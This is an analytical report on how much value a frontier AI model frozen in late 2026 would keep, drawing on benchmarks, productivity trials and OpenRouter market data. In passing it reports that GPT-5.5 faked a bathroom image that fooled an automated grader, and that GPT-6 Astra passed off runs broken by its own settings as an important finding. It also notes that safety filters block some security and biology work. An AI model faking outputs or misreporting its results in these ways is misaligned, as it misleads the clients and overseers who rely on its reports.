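All ten models date from 2025, and scores for newer ones are scarce. By June 2026, the tracker LLM Stats listed only one on its *CL-bench* page, MiniMax M3, at 20.5 percent. Adding software around the model doesn't seem to be an easy fix. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods on the benchmark and found they improved little on supplying the whole document. On *CLBench-V*, a similar test with images, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

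Models trained on old text offer the most extreme test, since everything modern is new to them. Levine and colleagues showed such models a few example programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after their training data ends, and asked them to write new ones. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, they solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model received a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow.

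A late-2026 frontier model is far more capable than these models and would start with knowledge of hundreds of programming languages. But the experiment does suggest that examples work best when they build on what the model already partly knows.

### What context costs

The user pays again each time a request includes the same information in the model's context window. Suppose the accounting office has a tax manual of 250,000 words, or about 450,000 tokens, and input costs an illustrative $5 per million tokens. Attaching the manual to one question costs $2.25. At 1,000 questions a month that is $2,250, more than twice what model A saves the office by drafting letters. If the software finds the right two pages and sends only those, each question costs about a cent. Developers usually charge less for text repeated from an earlier request, which narrows the difference.

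The cheaper method brings back the risk of retrieving the wrong pages. Sending the whole manual avoids that, but models use long inputs less well than short ones. Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that a model may accept a long input without being able to work with it. On CL-bench, every model that Dou and colleagues examined for this effect did worse as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5 solved over 20 percent fewer tasks with inputs above 120,000 tokens than with inputs below 15,000. Law is particularly difficult because later passages amend earlier ones. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of facts that change over a long document.

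A model that reads a manual in one conversation remembers none of it in the next, whereas a clerk who spent a week with the manual would have memorized most of it.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers this lack of memory the main reason present models would have limited value if progress stopped. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he quotes Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled completely. Patel instead estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

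The estimate is based on Patel's experience rather than data. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the results five out of ten. A human editor might start no better, but would notice what the audience liked and improve over the following months. With a model, users can only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played.

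An agent can keep notes between sessions, and when a session gets too long, software can replace the older text with a summary. Patel doubted that summaries could preserve much tacit knowledge outside programming. Even in programming, Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken effort to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use product. He may be right, but this solution is relevant only if "existing models" includes models with new post-training. Greenblatt also argued that most useful tasks had other obstacles, since agents in mid-2025 still fell short of programmers who had three hours to work. By METR's measure, agents have since moved well past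 three hours on software tasks, so their inability to learn may now account for more of what still limits them.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz argues that once somebody has worked out how to get AI to do a task, "that's it, it's done". A firm needs to write good instructions for a standard letter only once, and every copy of the model can use them. This works for procedures that somebody can write down, but not for an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy.

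By December 2025, Patel expected models to gradually become able to learn on the job, perhaps reaching human level in another 5 to 10 years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes how developers were meanwhile training models in advance on individual tools such as web browsers and Excel. A freeze would also end this training. Models could still use the tools they had practised with, but they would have to learn later ones from documents.

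#### A board game as a test of practice

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* provides the best measurements of learning from notes. An agent plays the opening of an obscure wilderness board game ten times and can reach up to 21 objectives. Only the better of the last two attempts counts, so the first eight are practice. Software condenses the context window whenever it fills up, and the agent's notes are its only dependable record of what it has learned. To separate learning from general skill, Epoch AI compares the result with that of an agent that gets only the two scored attempts.

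In July 2026, practice either made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 5 more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained 2 to 3. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

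This weakens Patel's argument considerably, at least for tasks with a clear score. The date of a plateau also matters, because the gains came from newer models that took better notes. A model frozen in late 2025 would have kept taking worse notes, however much space it had for them. One frozen in December 2026 would start with a real but limited ability to improve through practice.

Learning from context still has considerable limits. An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. In September, Epoch AI stopped running longer tests of 18 playthroughs because the extra practice had little effect, whereas a human editor can keep improving for years. Agents also get a score after every attempt at a game, which rarely happens in office work. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* covers 301 tasks in six sequences that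 reward the use of earlier experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from its context alone, earned the highest average reward of the 12 systems tested, 0.196, at a cost of about $30. The same model in Claude Code scored slightly lower and cost more.

### A model frozen in December 2026, used in 2031

Suppose developers release no new models after December 2026, and five years later the office still uses a frontier model from that month, along with a good search tool. The office wants help with three jobs that the model's training data did not cover.

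The easiest case is a new tax rule. Suppose a 2030 law lets small firms deduct 60 percent of the cost of equipment in the year they buy it and 10 percent in each of the next four years. A client who buys a $10,000 machine can deduct $6,000 the first year and then $1,000 a year for four years. The model's training already covers everything in the rule except the numbers, so it should calculate the deductions correctly if the text is in its context. CL-bench offers some support for this. Even the 2025 models passed at least 29 percent of tasks on legal rules and regulations, and GPT-5.1 passed more than 40 percent. These rates were well above the models' overall scores.

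The greater danger is that the model uses a rule from 2026 without looking anything up. The office can prevent most such mistakes by including in every request a short list of current rules and a warning that the model's memory of tax law is out of date. Advice on borderline cases would be less dependable. The models in CL-bench did much worse at giving legal advice on complicated situations than at finding and applying a provision.

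The model could probably also use a programming framework that appeared in 2029. Good documentation raised the best agents' scores on new features of Next.js to between 95 and 100 percent. An agent can also run its code and read the error messages, which exposes many mistakes. But those agents had already been trained on earlier versions of Next.js. With an entirely new framework, the model would have to read and test more in every session, so the work would be slower and more expensive than in a framework from 2026.

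A plateau might also slow down changes in software. If most programmers relied on models with fixed knowledge, developers of new frameworks would have good reason to write documentation for those models and to keep conventions the models already knew. The notice in Next.js is an early example of such documentation. Keeping familiar conventions would make old models useful for longer, but it would also hold back some better designs.

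The hardest case is a field whose basic ideas have changed. Suppose a client develops drugs, and a discovery in 2028 has overturned the way biologists interpret many of their experiments. The model could still summarize the new papers, explain their terms and answer questions about a particular passage, but it would struggle to judge which older results remain valid or which experiment to run next. Telling an agent that its memory is wrong works when one file name has replaced another. In a changed field, most of what the model remembers would still be right, and it would be hard to know which parts are not. The outdated parts would affect many small judgements that nobody would think to check.

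The office could not simply put the new knowledge in the model's context either, because even the largest context windows hold perhaps a few textbooks, and models use inputs of that length poorly. The model probably could not work out the new ideas by itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked frontier models to find a machine learning improvement that matched one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15 percent of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

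Discovering an idea is harder than learning it from a paper, so that result is only indirect evidence. The experiments with pre-1931 models are closer to the situation, but those models are tiny by current standards. A frontier model might do much better than these experiments suggest, particularly if the new ideas came with many worked examples. Five years is also a short time for a field's foundations to change, and most of the accounting office's clients will be in fields where they don't.

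## Which work current models do well enough

The accounting office's frozen model could still draft letters in 2031 and look up that year's tax rules. How much the office would lose by never getting a better one depends on which jobs current models already do well enough. "Well enough" can mean anything from "better than nothing" to "as good as anyone could want", so the term needs a definition before anyone can test whether a model meets it.

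### What "good enough" means

A model is good enough for a task when a better model would add less to the value of the work than it adds to the cost. If model A does the task at value *v*_A and cost *c*_A, and a better model B does it at *v*_B and *c*_B, then A is good enough when

*v*_B − *v*_A < *c*_B − *c*_A

B's letters are worth $50 a month more to the office than A's. A is therefore good enough for letters if B costs $80 a month more, but not if B costs only $30 more, even though A's letters are the same in both cases.

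Using a model takes time for waiting and checking as well as money, and the wait can be considerable with the strongest models. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) gives Artificial Analysis' figures for Claude Fable 5.2 at the setting that put it first on the firm's index. The model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and took more than four minutes to begin its answer. That is too slow and expensive for a routine letter, but a law firm with a night to search a large set of documents might accept it. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly recommends the model for tasks that are difficult, complex or long, but finds it not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

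The definition of "good enough" depends on cost, so a model can stop meeting it even if the task stays the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. If Astra costs no more to run, Sol is no longer good enough even for jobs it does perfectly, because a buyer can get the same result from Astra in about half the time.

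The definition also doesn't require the work to be good. A model may do a task badly and still be the best buy, because the next model up is expensive and hardly better. Most of the tests below instead measure whether a client or employer would accept the result.

### Four kinds of task

What a better model adds varies with the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Example | What a better model adds | What a frozen model is worth over time |
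|---|---|---|---|
| It has a ceiling | Translating a routine letter | Almost nothing, once the letter is right | Stays the same |
| More ability keeps paying | Research, large software projects | Better or more ambitious results | Stays the same, but falls further below what a better model could do |
| The value depends on rivals | Computer security, trading | An advantage, until rivals have it too | Holds only if rivals' models stop improving as well |
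| No model can do it yet | Playtesting a real-time video game | The whole value of the task | Nothing |

Tasks move between these rows. Reconciling the office's accounts was in the bottom row until model B arrived. Once a model reliably gets every entry right, the job will have a ceiling, and further improvements will add little. Better models therefore improve the results of such jobs a lot at first and then hardly at all. As Ball's objection implies, people who look only at jobs that models already do will mostly see the small gains.

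Some analysts think current models are good enough for many tasks but not for the most valuable ones. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects the strongest models to be worth the most, including chip design, biology, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) explains that the test leaves out fields such as government and real estate because many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Even the best models fail most tasks in the chosen fields. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 percent when the test came out on November 1, and by November 26 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 16.4 percent.

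Safety filters lower those scores by blocking some work in security and biology, so the models could do somewhat more than the leaderboard suggests. SemiAnalysis also wanted a test hard enough to separate future models, so 19.3 percent isn't an estimate of how much high-value work AI can do. The result does show that the need for better models is concentrated in certain fields. If progress stopped, chip designers would lose much more than estate agents, who might hardly notice.

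### Thirteen models on the same tasks

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured what better models add to ordinary professional work. The trial randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 language models of different sizes and ages. Most were recruited through the online platform Prolific, after a screening that rejected about nine in ten applicants. Each participant did a task from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts with suppliers. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced people from the same field graded the results on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and $30 for a grade of 5 or higher.

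Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent and the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. The models are now more than a year old, and this large benefit would remain if models stopped improving.

Merali estimated the effect of progress by fitting a line to the natural logarithm of the time taken against the model's release date. The logarithm fell by 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year, so a model released a year later cut the time by about 8 percent. Merali then estimated that training a model with ten times the compute cut the time by about 6 percent. Training compute was growing roughly sixfold a year, which accounts for 0.048 of the 0.083. Merali credits the remaining 0.035 to better algorithms and puts their share at 44 percent, although these figures give 42 percent.

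If that split is right, freezing training budgets would still leave a gain of about 3.5 percent a year for as long as algorithms kept improving. But the split is very uncertain. The compute estimate is so imprecise that the data are compatible with compute having no effect, and the remainder includes everything else that changed over time, such as users' growing experience.

The 8 percent may be too high. Merali gave participants without AI a date of November 2022, the start of the time scale. Unless the regression accounts for them separately, it would count part of the benefit of having any model as progress from one model to the next.

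The gains also differed by type of task. Each year of progress cut the time for analysis and writing by 10.7 percent. For tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet program and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the participants had only a text chatbot, so they had to operate the other programs themselves. Current agents can often operate those programs, and the trial didn't measure how much time that would save.

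#### Minutes saved and work done

An 8 percent improvement can look large or small depending on how it is measured. The table starts with a task that takes 25 minutes without AI, then applies Merali's average gain from having a model and five more years of progress at the same pace.

| | Minutes per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25.0 | 2.4 |
| Average model in the trial | 13.8 | 4.4 |
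| Five more years of progress | 9.1 | 6.6 |

Existing models save about 11 minutes on each task, and another five years of progress would save fewer than 5 more. An office with a fixed number of reports to write might reasonably decide that it already had most of the benefit. A consultancy that could sell every extra report would complete 2 more tasks an hour with existing models and another 2.2 after five years of progress, so a five-year freeze would deprive it of about as much extra output as existing models provide.

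Even in that comparison, every participant worked on tasks that people could already do without AI. A trial like this can measure how much faster people finish reports, but not the value of jobs that become possible later, where Ball expects most of the gain.

#### People who made the model's work worse

On the analysis and writing tasks, people in Merali's experiment averaged a grade of 3.52 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. Merali also had each model do these tasks alone. The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People improved the drafts of weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but worsened those of strong models, which scored between 5 and 6.

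They lost money by doing so, since a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. Merali's explanation is that people can improve work only if it is not much better than their own. They may also have felt they should contribute something, or failed to recognize which draft was good.

This is some of the plateau argument's clearest evidence of a capability overhang. An employer could have raised the average grade by a point or more without a better model by telling staff to leave good drafts alone. The finding also explains why someone might honestly report that a new model made no difference, since their own editing may have held the result at the same level.

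### Work that a client or employer would accept

OpenAI's GDPval measures how often a model working alone can match a professional. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, OpenAI had experts with an average of 14 years' experience design tasks from their own industries that each take a person four to seven hours. Models and other experts did the tasks, and a third group of experts compared the results without knowing which came from models. The human experts won narrowly in the first round. When models lost, it was more often because of bad formatting or failure to follow the instructions exactly than because of factual errors. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 performed at expert level on about 70 percent of the tasks.

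The same model, GPT-5.2, did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects such as redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Human evaluators judged GPT-5.2's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 percent of them.

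*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score on either would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The type of output probably explains much of the difference between 70 and 2.5 percent. GDPval tasks mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects often require skilled use of design, video or audio software.

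Scores on the index have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 scores of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. These models also ran with better software, including a second agent that criticized each result until the first had fixed it, so not all of the improvement came from the weights. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

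#### What the freelance projects imply for Ball's objection

When the index came out, the best agent completed 6 of the 240 projects acceptably. Fable 5 later completed 38, including at least 32 that AI had previously failed. Nearly all the gain came from those newly completed projects, since a client who already accepts a floor plan gains little from a slightly neater one. Within this sample, Ball is right about where the value of progress lies. But the sample includes a lot of design and video work, and we can't tell from it how much of the world's office work is similar.

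To save money on the 15.8 percent of projects that Fable 5 completed acceptably, a client would have to know in advance which ones they were. Otherwise, the client would also pay for the failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety allowed the model up to $150 of computing per project, and it succeeded about once in 6.3 attempts, so each accepted project could cost up to about $950, compared with an average professional fee of about $580. Many attempts probably cost less than the limit, but somebody also has to inspect all the failures.

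METR's time horizons are a poor guide to which freelance jobs a frozen model could do, because success rates on the index stay flat or rise slightly as projects take people longer. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Inspection can't yet be left to another model either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, and its overall acceptance rate for those models was correct. But its acceptance rate for GPT-5.5 was 17.9 percent, almost three times the rate that human judges found. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, which could be detected only by opening the crude 3D model behind it.

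#### Broad progress or a few sudden jumps

Most of the evidence so far concerns demanding projects, but Wensu Li, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) looked at more ordinary work. They collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers on more than 3,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's occupation descriptions. They found that models started at a high level and improved gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden surges on small groups of tasks.

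If most text work is like that, users would lose a little from a plateau on each of a very large number of tasks. Those losses would be easy to overlook, because nobody could point to a particular job that AI had been about to take over.

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how its researcher Anson Ho gave then-current agents three of the organization's own tasks in February 2026, and they failed all three. By October, Epoch had made this a regular test, with six models and 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff grade each result by hand, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

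In that round the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. Because models tend to meet the easier criteria, the score also doesn't mean that AI had done 65 percent of the work. They did best at clearly specified coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that needed judgement.

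A single bad judgement can spoil an experiment. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The rest of the experiment may have been competent, but a reader who trusted the conclusion would have been misled.

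Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 about 82 percent, although their scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index are nearly equal. Two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important results.

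"None on any task" overstates the models' failure a little, because Epoch drops tasks that models can do. It removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Success rates on a test that loses its easiest tasks this way will stay low even as AI takes over more of the organization's work. Epoch's work is also unusual. Few offices need someone to find the important result in an experiment, and the accounting office may never need that.

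The November scores are still relevant to a freeze at the end of 2026. If the tasks in both rounds were comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in about six weeks, but no task passed. An employer who buys only finished work would have gained nothing from that progress so far, and would miss most of its eventual benefit if the models stopped improving at that point.

### Right once and right every time

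Employers also need to know that a model will perform consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study, tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Each question belongs to a set of four versions that change the details but keep the task the same. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. From those answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on all of 16 tries, four at each version.

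The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86 percent of families. The last column of the table shows what the single-try score would imply if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
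| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |

The models are far more consistent than the last column suggests, because their errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Staff at a business can learn that a model always miscounts overlapping objects and avoid giving it that work, but if it occasionally fails on questions it usually answers correctly, somebody has to check everything.

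Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Its score on a single try was 7.7 points higher, a difference many users might not notice. The share of families for which it got all 16 answers right was 24 points higher, which could determine whether a firm lets it work alone.

More computation would improve a frozen model more on some tasks than on others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on questions about images. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of all wrong answers, so an office that works mainly with text would have fewer problems than the overall scores suggest.

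The test probably makes current models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People working without tools got 90.8 percent of a comparable set right on their first try. No person was given the same question four times, so it is unknown how people would do on the stricter measure.

### The tenth step

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory describes work in which one bad part can ruin the whole. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Applied to AI, the theory means that the value of automating one step depends on how well the other steps are done.

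Suppose a job has ten steps and each takes a person an hour. A model takes over the steps one by one, and its own time and cost are negligible. If it does *k* steps, the person spends 10 − *k* hours on each job and can finish 40/(10 − *k*) jobs in a 40-hour week.

| Steps the model does | Person's hours per job | Jobs per week | Jobs added by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | n/a |
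| 1 | 9 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | Staff time no longer sets a limit | |

With nine steps automated, every job still needs a person for the tenth, and if that person has gone home, the job waits until morning. But each additional automated step increases output by more than the one before. Automating the first step adds less than half a job a week, and automating the ninth adds 20. A firm that stopped at eight steps because recent gains had seemed modest would miss the two most valuable steps.

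The same reasoning applies to errors when a single mistake spoils the result. In a ten-step task, raising one step from 50 to 99 percent accuracy increases the chance of a good result by only half a percentage point if the other nine steps are each 60 percent accurate, but by 45 points if they are each 99 percent accurate.

Greater reliability can therefore be very valuable even if a new model automates no additional steps. Say a model does nine of a job's ten steps but makes enough mistakes that a person spends 20 minutes checking each step. The person spends three hours on checking and one hour on the tenth step, so they finish 10 jobs in a 40-hour week. If a better model made the checks unnecessary, they would finish 40. Fable 5.2 improves on the consistency of 5.1 in this way, but the improvement may not be large enough for a particular firm to stop checking.

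People who use this argument to dismiss existing models tend to leave out its conditions. A model that does nine steps reliably makes the person working with it ten times as productive, and that would remain true if the model never improved. The rising gains in the table also depend on someone wanting the extra work. If the firm only ever has four jobs a week, each automated step saves four hours a week, so automating the ninth step is worth no more than automating the first.

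Sometimes a better language model can't take over the remaining step. An accountant may have to count the stock in a client's warehouse, or the law may require a human signature. Once a model does the other steps reliably, improving at them adds almost nothing, even though the job still needs a person.

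## How fast buyers leave older models

Another test of whether current models suffice is whether customers keep buying them after better ones appear. The most detailed public records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer through a single connection. Its customers are mostly software makers, who can switch models by changing one line of code.

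*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses archived web pages to reconstruct the weekly sales of 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. Each version doesn't change after release, so customers who leave it have usually found something they like better.

### Half the share gone in twelve weeks

Zhang and colleagues measured each version's share of customer spending on paid models. They counted a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth of versions on sale by ability at launch. They measured its decline from four weeks after launch, when customers had had time to install it. From that point, the median frontier version lost half its share in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks and 96 percent in a year.

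GPT-4o reached 18 percent of spending after its release in May 2024 and had less than 1 percent a year later. Over its life, rival developers released 74 versions of similar or greater ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80 percent in early 2025, then lost three quarters of its share within four weeks after Anthropic released its successor.

Few versions lost share mainly to their successors. To identify what gained share, Zhang and colleagues used a comparison group of versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had not changed price. They assumed that these versions stay equally attractive, so if they lose share, something else must have become more attractive, and the researchers used sales figures to identify it. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year. This estimate comes from only 28 versions and depends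 on that assumption. If the comparison group is limited to versions at least a year old, the rivals' portion falls to 53 percent, but few versions are that old. The developer's own newer models took 14 percent, or about a third if customers tend to stay with one developer.

Zhang and colleagues also followed 277 applications and found that frontier versions lost share inside them nearly as fast as on the whole marketplace. This suggests that the decline did not come mainly from old applications losing users to new ones. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models about a week after it reached OpenRouter.

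Fast switching is only limited evidence that older models lose their value, because a slight improvement is reason enough to leave when switching is easy and the new model costs about the same. A customer who left after 12 weeks might have been able to keep using the old model for years.

### A small share of a much larger market

The 96 percent is a fall in market share, not revenue. Suppose a version earns $100,000 a week in a market worth $1 million a week, a share of 10 percent. A year later its share is 0.9 percent, but the market has grown to $12 million a week, so the version earns $108,000 a week.

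On OpenRouter, the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year had lost about 91 percent of their share of spending, while total spending had grown about twelvefold. The median version earned only 8 percent less than it had a year earlier. Customers still had plenty of work for year-old models, but nearly all their additional spending went to newer ones.

That comparison overstates how well older versions keep their revenue, because it leaves out the versions that developers withdrew sooner and because OpenRouter grew faster than the industry. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

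### Faster in programming than in translation

OpenRouter sorts requests by use, and versions lose share much faster in some uses than in others. The last column of the table shows how strongly buyers prefer more capable versions. The figures, based on Zhang and colleagues' estimates, are how many times as many tokens a version attracts as an otherwise equal version that is one standard deviation less capable. The frontier advances by about one standard deviation in a year.

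| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life of a frontier version's share | Token advantage of a more capable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 21 times |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 6 times |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 9 times |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 4.5 times |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 9 times |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 1.7 times |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decay | 6 times |

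Programmers leave older models fastest, while trivia users, whose questions have one right answer, care least about extra ability. This broadly fits the earlier distinction between tasks with and without a ceiling.

Translation fits this pattern less well, because its users still strongly preferred more capable models. It shows no decay partly because its users adopt new versions slowly, so a version's share keeps rising for much of its first year. Measured from each version's peak share, the half-life is about 62 weeks in translation and about 12 weeks in role-play. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline because a peak is partly luck, so role-play's true half-life is probably between 12 weeks and the seven months in the table.

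In 2026, buyers used newer models for programming than for translation. The average age of the models, weighted by tokens, was nine weeks in programming and 25 weeks in translation. Versions more than a year old handled 0.2 percent of the tokens in programming and 12 percent in translation.

Even satisfied buyers can't use a closed model forever, because its developer eventually stops serving it. Zhang and colleagues collected the retirement schedules of 141 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The median version stayed available for 16 months overall, 10 months at Google and 18 at OpenAI. Developers announced a retirement after a median of 11 months. By then, the version had 2.5 percent of its peak share left and had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

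Retirement therefore mostly follows the loss of customers instead of causing it. Retirement also means that hardly anyone has been able to use one closed model for five years. In a plateau, developers would have much less reason to withdraw a model because they would have nothing better to offer its users. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a user who has downloaded it.

### How a plateau would change the rate

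Zhang and colleagues explain the decay with a standard model of how buyers choose among products. Leaving out price and other features, a version with capability *k* gets the market share

*s* = *e*^(θ*k*) / (the sum of *e*^(θ*k*) over all versions)

where θ is buyers' sensitivity to capability. A frozen version's *k* is fixed, so the top of the fraction stays the same, but the bottom grows whenever a rival improves. If all the rivals improve at a rate *g*, the frozen version's share shrinks at the rate

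θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*

The factor 1 − *s* is the rivals' combined share. It is close to 1 for most versions, so the rate of decay is roughly buyers' sensitivity multiplied by rivals' growth. The frozen model's own ability affects the rate only through *s*.

For OpenRouter as a whole, θ is 2.74, *g* is 1.03 standard deviations a year and *s* averages 0.016, which gives a yearly loss of 2.78 log points. A loss of *x* log points leaves a fraction *e*^(−*x*) of the share, so about 6 percent would remain after a year. Frontier versions actually lost 2.56 log points of share to other products, which would leave about 8 percent.

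The formula also predicts the differences between uses fairly well on average. When Zhang and colleagues compared measured with predicted decay across 12 uses, the slope was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. For versions released after the period they used to estimate buyers' sensitivity, the slope was 1.03, with a wide interval of 0.63 to 1.38. Predictions for individual uses can be far off. In translation, the formula predicts a half-life of about 22 weeks, but the share did not decay at all.

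The table estimates the effect of a plateau, starting from the average weekly loss of 0.070 log points that Zhang and colleagues measured for frontier versions. The half-life is ln 2 divided by the weekly loss, or about ten weeks at this rate. The 12 weeks given earlier come from the path of the median version. The table assumes that all the decay comes from other models' improvement and that buyers' sensitivity stays the same.

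| Rivals' growth compared with the recent pace | Weekly loss in log points | Half-life | Share left after one year | Share left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.070 | 10 weeks | 3% | Almost none |
| Half | 0.035 | 20 weeks | 16% | 0.01% |
| A tenth | 0.007 | 99 weeks | 69% | 16% |
| None | 0 | No decay from this cause | 100% | 100% |

Today's models would keep their market share for years only if progress almost completely stopped. Halving the pace of progress would delay the loss by only a few months. Even at a tenth of the current pace, a model would lose most of its share within five years, though it could still do all the work it does now.

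The decay would also continue for a while after the last release, because buyers take time to switch models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about half of the eventual shift happens within five and a half weeks.

### Cheaper models of equal ability

The *g* in the formula is the growth of a version's rivals, weighted by their market shares. It can stay positive after the frontier stops because weaker models could still catch up. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues calculate that narrowing it by another 0.36 would raise the share of the free and open-weight alternatives from 19 to 39 percent. Every proprietary model would then lose about a quarter of its share, even if no new model beat the best existing one. These losses would end once the weaker models had caught up.

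They also work out a case in which every proprietary developer stops improving but open-weight models continue at the frontier's old pace. Proprietary developers would lose 0.53 log points of share a year, or about 41 percent. This case can't last long in a true plateau, because the open-weight models would soon overtake the proprietary ones and become the new frontier.

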